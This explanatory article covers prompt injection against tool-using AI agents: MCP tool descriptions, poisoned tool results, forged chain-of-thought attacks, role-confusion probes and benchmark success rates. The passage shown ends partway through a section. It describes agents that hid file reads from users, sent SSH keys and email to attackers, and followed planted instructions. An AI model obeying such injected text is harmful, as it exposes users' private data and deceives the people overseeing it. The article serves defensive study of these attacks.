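# Prompt injection through tools: how AI agents are led to call the wrong tool or trust false tool output

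## How an agent uses tools, and where outside text reaches it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools. A tool is ordinary software outside the model that might search a folder, query a database, send a message or delete a file. Prompt injection is an attack on software built around language models, in which someone plants text where the model will read it to steer what the model does. Agents give attackers more openings than simple chatbots do because they routinely read other people's text in emails, web pages, shared documents and code comments, and what they write next can trigger a real action.

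### One turn of the loop

An AI office assistant might have four tools, which read the user's inbox, search their files, delete a file, and post data to an outside API (an interface through which another company's computers accept requests from programs). The user asks the assistant to summarise the day's mail.

Before that request arrives, the developer has written a system prompt, which sets out how the assistant should behave. The software has also added a tool description for each of the four tools, giving its name, a plain-language explanation, and a list of its parameters. These form the start of the context, which is all the text the model receives before its next step. The software adds the user's request and sends the whole context to the model. The model returns either a final reply or a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and supplies its arguments. For the mail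 summary, it calls the inbox tool with today's date as the argument.

Only the software around the model accesses the mailbox directly. It reads the model's call, runs the tool, and appends the result (here, the day's emails) to the context. It then sends the context back to the model, which may call another tool or write the summary. The loop ends when the model determines that the task is complete.

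Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, describe this cycle and trace the problem to the context, which combines instructions and data with no enforced boundary between them. Labels may mark which text came from the developer, the user or a tool, but the model reads it all together. Text also stays in the context from step to step, so an email that entered at the first step is normally still there when the model later chooses which file to search for or, if things go wrong, which file to delete.

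Checking the form of a tool call does not catch this. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separates a call's syntactic validity, meaning that it fits the tool's interface, from its semantic authorisation, meaning that the task, purpose and destination permit it. A request to delete an existing file is syntactically valid if the path is spelled correctly, whatever led the model to write it.

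### The Model Context Protocol

The developer of the office assistant could write all four tools or connect tools that other people have published. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting published tools. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release post of 28 July reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users, but the figure suggests that many developers now build on the standard.

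MCP divides the work among three kinds of program: hosts, servers and clients. The host is the application the user runs, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. A server is a program that offers tools, and it may run on the user's machine or on another company's. The host creates a separate client for each server, and each client communicates only with its server. Suppose the assistant's inbox tool comes from a mail provider's server, its two file tools from a server on the user's laptop, and its posting tool from another company's server. The host then runs three clients.

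Two messages matter for what follows, and the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, sets out both:

- With `tools/list`, the client asks a server what it offers. The server returns each tool's name, its description and an input schema, which lists the parameters and can carry a short description of each. A weather tool, for instance, might have a "location" parameter with the note that it takes a city name or zip code.
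- With `tools/call`, the client sends the name of the chosen tool and the arguments that the model filled in. The server runs the tool and returns the result, often as plain text.

Between these two messages, the host gathers the tools from all connected servers into a single registry for the model, as the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* explains. After each call, the host adds the result to the same conversation.

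The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This limits what a server can learn, but does much less to limit what it can influence, because one model reads text from every server. For example, the third company's server cannot open a file on the user's laptop, but it can still supply text to a model that can.

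The specification leaves most of the protection to the host. It recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, and that applications show the user which tools the model can see. But a host can follow the message format perfectly without asking the user anything.

### Read, write and destructive tools

The office assistant's four tools differ in how much harm a wrong call could do. The tools that read the inbox and search the files are read tools, because they change nothing outside the model. A write tool does change something, by sending, paying, editing, merging or, in this case, posting data to another company. A destructive tool is a write tool whose effect is hard or impossible to undo, most clearly permanent deletion. A delete tool that moves files to a recoverable bin would be much less of a worry.

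MCP lets the publisher of a server mark these differences with annotations, short fields that describe a tool's behaviour. In a March post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers explain that one field marks a tool as read-only and another marks its changes as destructive rather than additive. If the publisher leaves the fields blank, a client should assume that the tool can change things and that the changes may be destructive. The fields are hints and don't restrict what the tool does, so a dishonest publisher can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. For this reason, the specification requires clients to distrust annotations unless they trust the server.

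Read tools also carry risk. The inbox tool brings strangers' text into the context, and the search tool brings in private documents. The maintainers borrow a test from the software developer Simon Willison, who calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally the "lethal trifecta". An agent with all three can find private data and send it to whoever wrote the untrusted content. The office assistant has all three even without its delete tool. No single tool creates this risk, and because users routinely combine tools from several servers, the publisher of any one server cannot know whether it is present.

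### Where an attacker can write

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) identifies three places where outside text enters an agent's context through MCP, each at a different moment.

| Place | When it bears on the model's choice | Who can write there | In the office assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool description | While the model plans and picks a tool | The publisher of the tool server | The explanation of what the posting tool does |
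| Parameter description | While the model fills in the arguments | The publisher of the tool server | The note on what belongs in the posting tool's "message" field |
| Tool result | While the model works out what to do next | The publisher, and anyone whose content the tool fetches | The subject and body of an email |

The publisher of a server has the widest reach. In Shaikh and Montaruli's threat model, the attacker publishes a server as a package or a registry entry and waits for somebody to install it. The attacker needs no other access to the victim's machine and cannot alter the system prompt, the user's messages or the model. Once the user connects the server, its tool descriptions enter the context before any task begins. Security researchers call hiding instructions in such a description "tool poisoning".

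Choi and colleagues assume instead that all the tools and services are benign and work as designed. Their attacker only sends an email or posts a comment on a page that the agent will later read. The attacker's text can reach the agent only through tool results, and only when the agent fetches it. But the user doesn't have to install anything, and anyone who knows the user's email address can put text in their inbox.

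Even a single tool result can contain text from different sources. Choi and colleagues give the example of an email that an inbox tool might return, with an identifier, a sender, a subject and a body. The mail service generates the identifier and the sender field. The person who wrote the email controls the subject and the body, and can put anything there, including text that imitates the other fields. A tool result can therefore mislead an agent without containing a command, if the model mistakes text written by a stranger for information from the mail service.

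### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" is older than the kind of agent described here. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, was asked to translate text that contained an instruction to ignore the task and produce a specific phrase instead, and it did. The next day, Willison (2022) proposed calling this prompt injection in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*.

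Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an attack on databases. A careless program builds a database command by pasting a visitor's input into it, and a visitor who types the right punctuation can turn that input into a command. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the data separately. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but in April 2023 he added a note to his post saying that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

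Goodside's examples show direct prompt injection, in which the attacker's text is part of the input someone gives the model directly, such as a user's message. The target is typically the developer, whose application then does something it was not built to do. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the text in content that the agent reads while working. Greshake and colleagues (2023) brought this form to wide attention in *Not what you've signed up for*. They argued that an attacker can affect users remotely once applications retrieve outside content and call other services, and they demonstrated attacks on applications they had built and on real systems, including Microsoft's Bing Chat.

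Indirect injection is especially troublesome because the user becomes the victim. A user who types a malicious instruction into the office assistant is misusing their own access, but when the instruction arrives in an email, the user has only asked for a summary and their files are at risk.

Tool poisoning fits the definition a little loosely, because a tool description is in the context before the agent reads anything for the task. Some researchers classify it as indirect injection. Shaikh and Montaruli distinguish it from the work of Greshake and colleagues because the text travels in structured protocol fields that every framework passes on in the same way. The boundary matters less than the fact that in all these cases the text comes from neither the user nor the developer.

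### The confused deputy

Security researchers called a similar failure the "confused deputy" long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code, in a system directory. The compiler recorded statistics in a file there, so the staff gave it permission to write to the directory. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

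Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler running with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and its own licence, without being able to specify which one it was using for which file. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file but could not direct it to write to the billing file, because the user had no capability for that file.

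Much of this applies to AI agents. The office assistant has the user's authority over the user's files, while the sender of an email has none. If the email leads the model to call the delete tool, the file system receives a valid request from an authorised program. Hardy also observed that the compiler's code was correct when written and became wrong when someone added the permission. The same happens to a mail summariser when its developer connects a delete tool.

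The analogy is weaker in describing what went wrong inside the deputy. *Silent Egress* (February 2026) says that a traditional confused deputy is unclear about whom it serves, whereas an agent is unclear about what that person intended. The agent cannot reliably tell the user's request to open a page from an instruction written on the page. *Approval Laundering* (2026) adds that the deputy is now a loop controlled by a model rather than a fixed piece of code, and that nobody can list in advance everything it might do.

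Some researchers would not apply the term to a malicious email. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves it for cases in which the authenticated user lacks permission. In its example, an employee who isn't allowed to open the salary database requests the data through an agent that has access. This is closer to Hardy's story, in which the person who ran the compiler was also the one who exceeded their permissions.

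These differences affect which fixes work. Hardy's compiler wrote files for two known purposes, and a programmer could attach the right authority to each. In an agent, one model writes every call from a context that mixes the user's instructions with outside text. Capabilities would still limit the damage, because an assistant without access to the delete tool cannot delete. But they would not show whether a permitted call came from the user's request or from an email. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In its report on the post, The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, said that the traditional fixes for confused deputies do not apply to language models.

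### What an attack success rate counts

Researchers usually measure prompt injection by its attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. However, they define success differently. If an email tries to make the office assistant post a confidential file to an attacker's address, one researcher might count a success when the model writes the tool call, another when the software sends it, and a third only when the file arrives.

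Shaikh and Montaruli recorded these stages separately. They tested 12 agent frameworks with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, ran the tools for real, and set up their own server to catch stolen data. Overall, 22.9% of the attacks succeeded. In 64.9% of those successes, the evidence was that the software had dispatched the attacker's tool call. In another 23.0% there was confirmed contact with the attacker's address, and in the remaining 12.1% the secret itself had arrived. If they had counted only the arrivals, the rate would have been just under 3%. The lower figure is not necessarily fairer, since a call that fails to deliver a secret in one setting may work in another. Two studies could therefore report rates of 23% and 3% for the same behaviour.

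Dong and colleagues measured disclosure at an earlier point. They counted a session as a disclosure when the model put protected personal details into the arguments of a proposed call, which they captured locally and never sent. This happened in 60 of 120 sessions (50%). No explicit policy restricted the details in 30 of the 120 sessions. Among the other 90, the count was 40 (44%).

The mix of models and attacks matters at least as much. The 22.9% figure averages results ranging from 0.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro, so a different selection of models would have changed it substantially. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, warns that injection studies differ in their agents, attack sets and success criteria. It describes an older benchmark of 1,054 test cases, in which attacks on a GPT-4 agent succeeded about a quarter of the time, and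 more often when the testers reinforced the injected instruction.

A low success rate per attempt can also mislead when an attacker can easily make many attempts. If each email had a 1% chance of success and the chances were independent, a hundred emails would give the attacker about a 63% chance of at least one success. The chances are probably not independent, because if one email fails, a near copy of it will often fail too. Varying the wording between attempts would bring them closer to independence.

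## Why a model takes outside text for instructions

The software that runs the office assistant keeps an exact record of which text came from the user and which came from an email, but it doesn't pass that record to the model. The model receives one long sequence of tokens (words and word fragments) and has to infer who wrote what from the sequence itself.

### Role labels

Before each step, the software formats the conversation using a chat template, a set of rules that puts a marker at the start and end of each message and a role label just after the opening marker. The usual roles are system, user, assistant (the model's own replies) and tool. Reasoning models have another role for their chain of thought, the working notes they write before they answer.

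*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how these roles came about. Early language models continued whatever text they received, so a model given "What is 1+1?" might add "What is 2+2?". Users got answers by laying out their prompts like a script, with one line for the user and the next for the assistant. Developers later turned the names in the script into formal labels that software inserts. These labels began as a formatting trick, but they now also have to mark which text the model should trust.

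An attacker can't insert a genuine marker by typing one. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) explains that the markers are special tokens that only the chat template can produce. If an email contains the characters that spell out a marker, the software converts them into several ordinary text tokens. A model could therefore identify the source of any passage by going back to the last special token and reading the role after it, and even a two-layer network could learn to do this.

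But ordinary training doesn't force a model to learn that rule. User messages usually read like requests and tool results usually look like data, so a model can almost always infer the role correctly from the style. This fails when a tool result contains text that reads like a user message.

### The instruction hierarchy

Labels matter for security because developers give each role a different level of authority. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to give system text priority over user text, and user text priority over tool results. If the developer forbids the office assistant to send files outside the company, the assistant should refuse when a user asks it to send one. If the user asks for a summary of the inbox and one email contains a request to delete a file, the assistant should report the request and leave the file alone, because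 it should treat tool results as information and not as instructions.

Models follow this ordering unevenly, even between the system and the user. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON (a data format) or in plain prose. Every model followed the instructions more than 94% of the time when there was no conflict. When the system prompt contained one instruction from a pair and the user's message contained the other, the share of responses that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96%.

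Some of that spread could come from a preference for one format or for whichever instruction comes first. As a control, the researchers put both instructions in the user's message. Compared with that baseline, three models gave the system prompt more weight, three gave it less, and two treated the positions about the same. One of those two was Gemma-3-27B, whose chat template has no separate system role.

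Features unrelated to authority also affect which instruction a model follows. In *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), 12 of 13 models followed the higher-ranking instruction more often when the two instructions were in different languages. The average gain was only 3 percentage points, but it suggests models use any visible break between two texts to help tell them apart.

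### Measuring the separation of instructions and data

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, asked a more basic question: does a model behave differently when the same request moves from the place for instructions to the place for data? They treat a model *g* as having two inputs, one for each. Given a task *s*, some data *d* and an extra request *x*, they define its separation score as

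sep(*g*) = E[ D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

Here D measures how much the model's possible outputs differ between the two arrangements, and E is the average over many examples. A model that joined its two inputs would score zero, because moving the request would not change its possible outputs.

Nobody can compare every possible output, so the researchers look for a word that shows whether the model carried out the request. In one example, the model is asked to classify the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, and the passage ends by asking what a group of crows is called. The word "murder" would almost never appear in an analysis of the passage, but it will appear if the model answers the question. The practical score uses only the examples in which the word appears when the request is among the instructions. It is the share of those examples in which the word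 does not appear when the request is in the data.

No model achieved high separation on a set of 9,160 such examples. Rewording the prompts and fine-tuning the models either helped little or made the models less useful. These results come from single exchanges with models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't reliably indicate how often a current agent would fail.

A model can take outside text for instructions even when the text isn't malicious. Zverev and colleagues give the example of a model acting as an email client, with instructions never to obey requests found in emails. A friendly email about a team event included a request to send back a confirmation. The user had asked only for a summary, but the model sent the confirmation.

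Such a mistake has two possible explanations, and the output looks the same in both cases. The model may have mistaken the sentence for a request from the user, or it may have correctly identified the sentence as part of an email and followed it anyway.

### Forged reasoning as a test

Ye and colleagues argue for the first explanation, which they call role confusion. On this account, a model infers the role of a text from features such as its style, so text that imitates a trusted role gains that role's authority. To test this, they designed an attack that should work only if the model misjudges the source of a text. The attacker adds text that imitates the model's own chain of thought and gives a reason for complying. The model should be more likely to act on that reason if it mistakes the text for its own reasoning than if it recognises the text as external and examines the reason critically.

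They first tried this in ordinary chat, using 313 harmful requests and six OpenAI models. Bare requests and standard attempts to get around the models' safety training succeeded 0–4% of the time. With the forged reasoning, the success rate exceeded 80% for o4-mini and the two open gpt-oss models, and ranged from 17% to 52% for the three GPT-5 models. Absurd justifications worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% versus 63%).

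The second experiment is closer to the office assistant. An agent with command-line access had to summarise a web page that it received as a tool result. The page contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets to an outside server. Plain injections succeeded 0–2% of the time on most of the models, but 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b. When the page also imitated the model's reasoning, the rate rose to 56–70% on every model. A model's low rate for plain injections therefore did not predict how well it would resist better-disguised ones.

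To test whether the forged reasoning was persuasive regardless of who seemed to have written it, the researchers had another model rewrite each forgery in ordinary prose, keeping the argument but removing the target model's style. In the chat test, success fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, altering only the sentence structure cut success by 35 percentage points, and replacing one characteristic phrase cut it by 19.

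This is strong evidence that style matters, but it is evidence about behaviour. Rewriting the text could change the outcome without changing whom the model attributes the text to.

### Role probes

Ye and colleagues looked inside the models with role probes. These are simple classifiers that predict the role from a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes each token.

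If such a probe were trained on real conversations, it could learn to recognise the style of user text and ignore the label, because text with a user label nearly always sounds like a user. If it then classified an injection as user text, we would learn little about how the model combines style and label.

Ye and colleagues avoided this by placing each passage of ordinary web text inside five different labels (system, user, chain of thought, assistant and tool). The words were identical in all five versions, so the probe could distinguish the versions only by the label's effect on the activations. The researchers also controlled for the position of the text and excluded the label tokens.

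For each token, the probe gives a probability for each role. The researchers call the probability of the user role "Userness", or

Userness(*t*) = P(user | *h*ₜ)

where *h*ₜ is the model's activation at token *t*. "Toolness" and "CoTness" (for chain of thought) work the same way.

The first test of the probe used a gpt-oss-20b conversation about growing tomatoes. With the correct labels in place, the model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85%. Removing every label lowered this only to 83%. With the whole conversation inside user labels, CoTness was 85% and the Userness of the reasoning was only 2%. The probe had learned only from labels, yet it responded almost entirely to style. The most natural reading is that the model represents "labelled as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in largely the same way.

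The next test matches the situation of an agent reading an email. The researchers placed real user messages from 200 conversations inside tool labels.

| Model | Userness with the correct user label | Userness inside a tool label | Toolness inside a tool label |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
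| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

If the label decided the matter, Userness would fall to nearly zero inside a tool label. It fell by between 3 and 12 points.

Finally, the researchers tested whether this confusion predicts successful attacks. They surrounded the same command to steal a file with 212 different framing texts, some of which claimed that the command came from the user, the assistant or a tool. They hid these framed commands in web pages and ran 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, measuring Userness over the command alone. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest.

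Userness still predicted an attack's success after the researchers controlled for the claimed role. This control matters because a claim to come from the user might help an attack for some reason other than role confusion. The researchers didn't change Userness directly while keeping the text the same, so the result fits a causal account well but doesn't quite prove it.

### Does the model misjudge the source, or obey anyway?

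Models' answers about who sent a text are further evidence of role confusion. When Edelman and colleagues asked models who had sent each part of a conversation, the models misattributed part of a tool result only when it came from an injection that had fooled them. This check became unreliable when the injection also told the model how to answer the question. One model then misattributed almost none of the injections, although they still fooled it. A model's answer is therefore weak evidence of how it treats a text when it acts.

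Other findings seem to favour the second explanation. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on eight open models to predict whether the latest tool result contained an injection. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random case with an injection above a random case without one. Guessing would give 0.5. On types of task, attack and system prompt absent from the probes' training data, the best score for each model was between 0.93 and 0.98. For Qwen3-8B, the probe scored 0.999 on attacks that the researchers had refined until they succeeded, so the agent did what the attacker wanted even though its activations contained a detectable signal of the injection.

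These findings can both be true, because Dong, Liu and colleagues measured whether an injection was present, while Ye and colleagues measured which role its words resembled. A model could represent a command as user-like and also represent something in the tool result as odd. And the fact that a classifier can extract information from a model doesn't show that the model uses it.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, tested that gap. They gave two small open models prompts that asked them either to carry out a command or to summarise a note containing the same command. A probe could tell the two cases apart with an AUROC of about 0.92, even when quotation marks and other formatting gave no help. In one of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B, they then altered the activations along the direction that separates instructions from data. This never changed which tool the model chose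 up to layer 16, but it changed the choice in 82–98% of cases at layers 18 to 22. The distinction was readable well before the layers where altering it affected the choice.

In that experiment, the wording of the user's request determined whether the command was an instruction or data, and no tool label was involved. The result shows that models can represent the difference when a user spells it out. In a simulated Slack workspace, however, edits along the same direction left the success rate of injection attacks close to its starting level of 34.6%, so this signal did not by itself determine whether those attacks succeeded.

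Balp-Straffon and colleagues found something similar in Llama-3.1-8B, the model that followed the system prompt only 10% of the time. A probe could predict which of the conflicting instructions the model would follow with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% from surface features of the prompts. But the probe's accuracy doesn't show which source the model attributed each instruction to.

The role probes show that a text's style affects how four open models, with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, represent its source more than its label does. In one of those models, the degree of confusion about the source also predicts whether an attack will work. This is good evidence that misjudging the source is an important cause of prompt injection, but it doesn't show that it is the only cause. Some attacks probably succeed because a model gives too much weight to a command whose source it has correctly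 identified.

### What is known about closed models

Probes need access to a model's activations, which companies don't give outside researchers for closed models. Ye and colleagues could only test the behaviour of o4-mini and the GPT-5 models. The same forged reasoning worked on these models as on the open ones, which suggests a similar weakness, but similar behaviour can have different internal causes.

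As a baseline, Edelman and colleagues measured how often each model carried out a malicious task when the user asked for it. They also measured how often it did so when a tool result imitated both the style and the formatting of a user message. The rates were 49.8% and 47.8% for GPT-5.4, and 28.6% and 29.7% for Claude Opus 5, so for these models the disguised tool result was about as effective as the user's own request. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 did somewhat better, with the disguised version succeeding about two-thirds as often as the direct request.

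These figures come from a setting that favours the attacker, who could insert any characters into the tool result. Many real tools filter or alter some characters, which would weaken the imitation. The test also doesn't show whether a model mistakes the source or barely considers it.

The same researchers qualify the claim that style is what matters. They gave models conversations with either misleading content or fake formatting, and asked whether a given passage was a tool result. Misleading content fooled GPT-5.4 more often than fake formatting did. Gemini 3.6 Flash was fooled more often by fake formatting, and hardly ever by content. Models seem to rely on different mixes of cues, and an attacker who imitates both doesn't need to know a particular model's mix. Training can shift the mix without removing the problem. When the researchers trained an open model to resist misleading content,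 it remained vulnerable to fake formatting.

### Why SQL's solution does not carry over

The standard fix for SQL injection is a parameterised query. The database first parses the command with a placeholder for the visitor's text, then treats whatever fills the placeholder as a value, even if it looks like a command.

The NCSC argues that a database handles instructions and data differently. It carries out instructions, and it stores or uses data. A language model has no such division and only predicts the next token from the text so far. In the NCSC's example, a recruiter uses a system to score CVs, and one CV contains a hidden sentence telling the system to approve the candidate. The recruiter's criteria and the candidate's sentence are both text that affects the model's prediction.

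Special tokens mark the boundary of a tool's output, and an attacker can't produce a real one. They still give weaker protection than parameterised queries, where the database's own code guarantees that a value will not run as a command. The label on a tool's output is just another input to the same network that processes the output. Training can teach the model to give commands under that label less weight, but nothing guarantees that they will have no effect.

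Blocking all influence from tool results wouldn't work either, because the assistant has to understand an email to summarise it. Sometimes the user also wants it to follow instructions in an email, such as a colleague's list of changes to make. Yu and colleagues point out that the same command can be authorised in one context and merely data in another. Parameterised queries don't have this problem, because the programmer decides in advance which part is the command.

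Written warnings have the same weakness as labels, in that other text can outweigh them. In *Weighing the Envelope*, Han (2026) gave agents a set of tools that included a malicious one, along with a written warning to inspect any tool's code before using it. The warning cut the rate at which agents went along with the malicious tool from 90.6% to 9.4%. When the agent's stored memory also contained a claim that the user had already approved the tool, the rate rose to 61.7%.

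Some researchers are trying to build the separation into the model, by adding role information to every token or by processing each role in its own stream. Edelman and colleagues note that these researchers report better resistance to injection, but that nobody has yet tested the designs against forged markers. The NCSC, however, thinks prompt injection may never be fully solved as SQL injection was. This judgement is based on how current models work and doesn't prove that every possible model would have the same problem. For now, developers have little choice but to plan for a model that will sometimes misidentify where text came from.

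## Instructions hidden in tool descriptions

The office assistant can summarise an email without obeying anything in it. Tool descriptions are harder to handle safely, because the model has to follow a description to use the tool properly. The description explains when to call the tool and what to put in each parameter, and a legitimate one may tell the model to call another tool first. Tool poisoning exploits this by hiding malicious instructions among the legitimate ones, so the model reads them together.

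### From the tool list to the harmful call

Suppose the company that supplies the posting tool is dishonest and wants a private file from the user's laptop. Its server can't open the file, but the assistant's search tool can. The attack takes four steps:

1. The user connects the company's server. The client sends `tools/list`, and the server returns a description that explains how to post data and also contains an instruction to fetch the private file first.
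2. The host adds this description to the context, next to the descriptions of the honest tools. The user hasn't asked for anything yet.
3. The user approves the server after seeing the tool's name and perhaps a short summary.
4. The user later asks the assistant to post the day's summary. The model treats the extra instruction as part of the procedure, fetches the file with the search tool, and includes its contents in what it posts.

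The search tool works as its publisher intended throughout. Microsoft (2026) published guidance on attacks through MCP tools on 30 June. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* (2026) reports Microsoft's warning that poisoned descriptions can lead agents to leak data through approved tool calls. The model doesn't have to call the poisoned tool, because the tool's description is already in the context and can contain instructions for using a different tool.

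In this example the user had to connect a malicious server, which is an obstacle for the attacker. WebMCP, a newer system, lowers that obstacle by letting websites offer tools directly to visiting agents. Search Engine Journal's *The WebMCP Tools You Expose To Agents* quotes guidance from Google's Chrome team, which warns that a site may hide instructions in the names, parameters or descriptions of its tools. An agent could then be exposed to a poisoned description just by opening a page.

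Some evidence suggests that tool poisoning occurs outside the laboratory. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, Ox Security examined 542,207 software components between July and October 2026 and found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of the MCP servers it flagged as suspicious. Ox sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in such findings. The figure covers only flagged servers and doesn't measure how common poisoning is among all servers or how many users it has harmed.

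### The Invariant Labs demonstration

The name "tool poisoning" comes from Invariant Labs, a security company that published the attack on 1 April 2025. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes two experiments with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.

For the first experiment, the researchers wrote a tool that added two numbers and took a side note as a third parameter. In the tool's description, they told the model to read two files and put their contents in the side note, falsely claiming that the tool would not work otherwise. One file held Cursor's MCP settings, which often include passwords for other servers. The other was the user's private SSH key, which gives access to remote computers. They also told the model not to mention the files and to give the user a detailed explanation of addition.

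When the user asked for a sum, the agent read both files and sent their contents to the malicious server. Cursor did ask the user to confirm the call, but it showed a simplified summary, and even the expanded view left out the full side note. The user was therefore approving a call without seeing what was in it. (How well approval screens work in general is a matter for a later section.)

The researchers demonstrated the attack on a single agent and reported no success rate. The demonstration showed that the attack needs no flaw in the user's computer and no malicious code in the tool, since the function only added two numbers.

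### Descriptions that change after approval

Even if a user reads the full description before approving a server, the server can return a different one later. Invariant Labs called this a "rug pull" and compared it to an older problem with software packages, where a publisher builds trust with a harmless version and then uploads a malicious one.

Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, examined how MCP handles changes to tool descriptions. A server can notify the client that its tools have changed, which prompts the client to fetch the new list, but the protocol doesn't require the client to ask the user for approval again. In tests with three server libraries, a changed description reached the model's context without new approval.

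Invariant Labs proposed that clients "pin" each tool. The client computes a hash (a short fingerprint of the text) when the user approves a description, then compares it with the hash of any description the server returns later. If one character differs, the client can block the tool or ask the user to review it. Shaikh and Montaruli found no framework that compared successive descriptions in this way, although the check would take little computation and wouldn't need a language model.

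Pinning would probably stop only a minority of malicious servers, however. According to Infosecurity Magazine's account of the Ox data, 82% of them were already malicious in the first version Ox saw, so a client that pinned one would keep the poisoned text. Pinning would still protect users of a popular, honest server whose publisher sells it or loses control of it, which might be the more damaging case.

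### One server's text and another server's tool

In its second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to two servers. A trusted server provided a tool for sending email, and a malicious one another tool for adding numbers. The description of the adding tool claimed that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to a particular address. When the user asked the agent to email somebody else, the agent sent the message to the attacker's address instead.

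Invariant Labs called this "shadowing". The model called only the trusted email tool, so the log of tool calls contained no sign of the malicious server. The wrong address appeared in the call's arguments, but the agent never mentioned it to the user.

MCP kept the servers separate, and the malicious server never contacted the email server or saw the conversation. But nothing reliably limited each description to its own tool, so approving the adding tool in effect allowed its publisher to give instructions about every other tool the user had connected.

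### MCPTox

Invariant Labs had shown that tool poisoning could work, but not how often. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) were the first to measure this on a large scale, in *MCPTox*. They took 353 genuine tools from 45 real MCP servers. In each test, they added a poisoned tool to the list the model received and gave the model an ordinary request. They counted the attack as a success only if the model called a legitimate tool in a way that would carry out the attacker's action. They counted a call to the poisoned tool itself as a failure because it would be easier to notice.

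The benchmark had 1,312 test cases in the 2025 preprint and 1,348 when Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) published it in March. Its "20 agents" are 16 models, four of which the researchers tested both with and without reasoning. Attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average and 72.8% on OpenAI's o1-mini, the most vulnerable model.

The models rarely refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at under 3%. When an attack failed, the model usually carried on with the user's request as if the poisoned text weren't there. In another 18.9% of failures, it called the poisoned tool directly. A low attack success rate in this study is therefore weak evidence that a model recognised anything suspicious.

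Wang and colleagues also took malicious instructions from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which the attacker's text arrives in a tool result, and moved them into tool descriptions. On the small model Qwen3-8B, these attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time with reasoning on and never with it off. The attacks written for tool descriptions succeeded 41.8% of the time with reasoning on and 14.0% with it off.

The researchers offer two explanations. An instruction in a tool result is the newest text in the context when the model decides what to do, whereas a description is one of many that have been there from the start. The InjecAgent instructions also named an action without saying when to perform it, so nothing connected them to the user's request. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the researchers didn't test the same instructions with a condition added. It also used only one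 model. Still, it suggests that testing an agent with malicious emails may reveal little about how it handles poisoned descriptions, so developers should test both.

### Twelve frameworks and eighteen models

MCPTox examined the calls that models wrote but didn't run them. It also treated each agent as a single unit, although developers usually build agents with a framework, a software library that connects the model to its tools. A framework could in principle check tool descriptions before the model reads them. Shaikh and Montaruli, who reported the 22.9% overall success rate cited earlier, investigated whether any framework does this.

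In each run, the agent had access to a malicious server and a legitimate one with five tools for handling files and sending web requests. The researchers planted a secret in a shared folder. The user's request was harmless, and the researchers watched for signs that the agent had read the secret or contacted a server they controlled. Over three days in July 2026, they tested every combination of 12 frameworks, 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, for a total of 9,720 runs.

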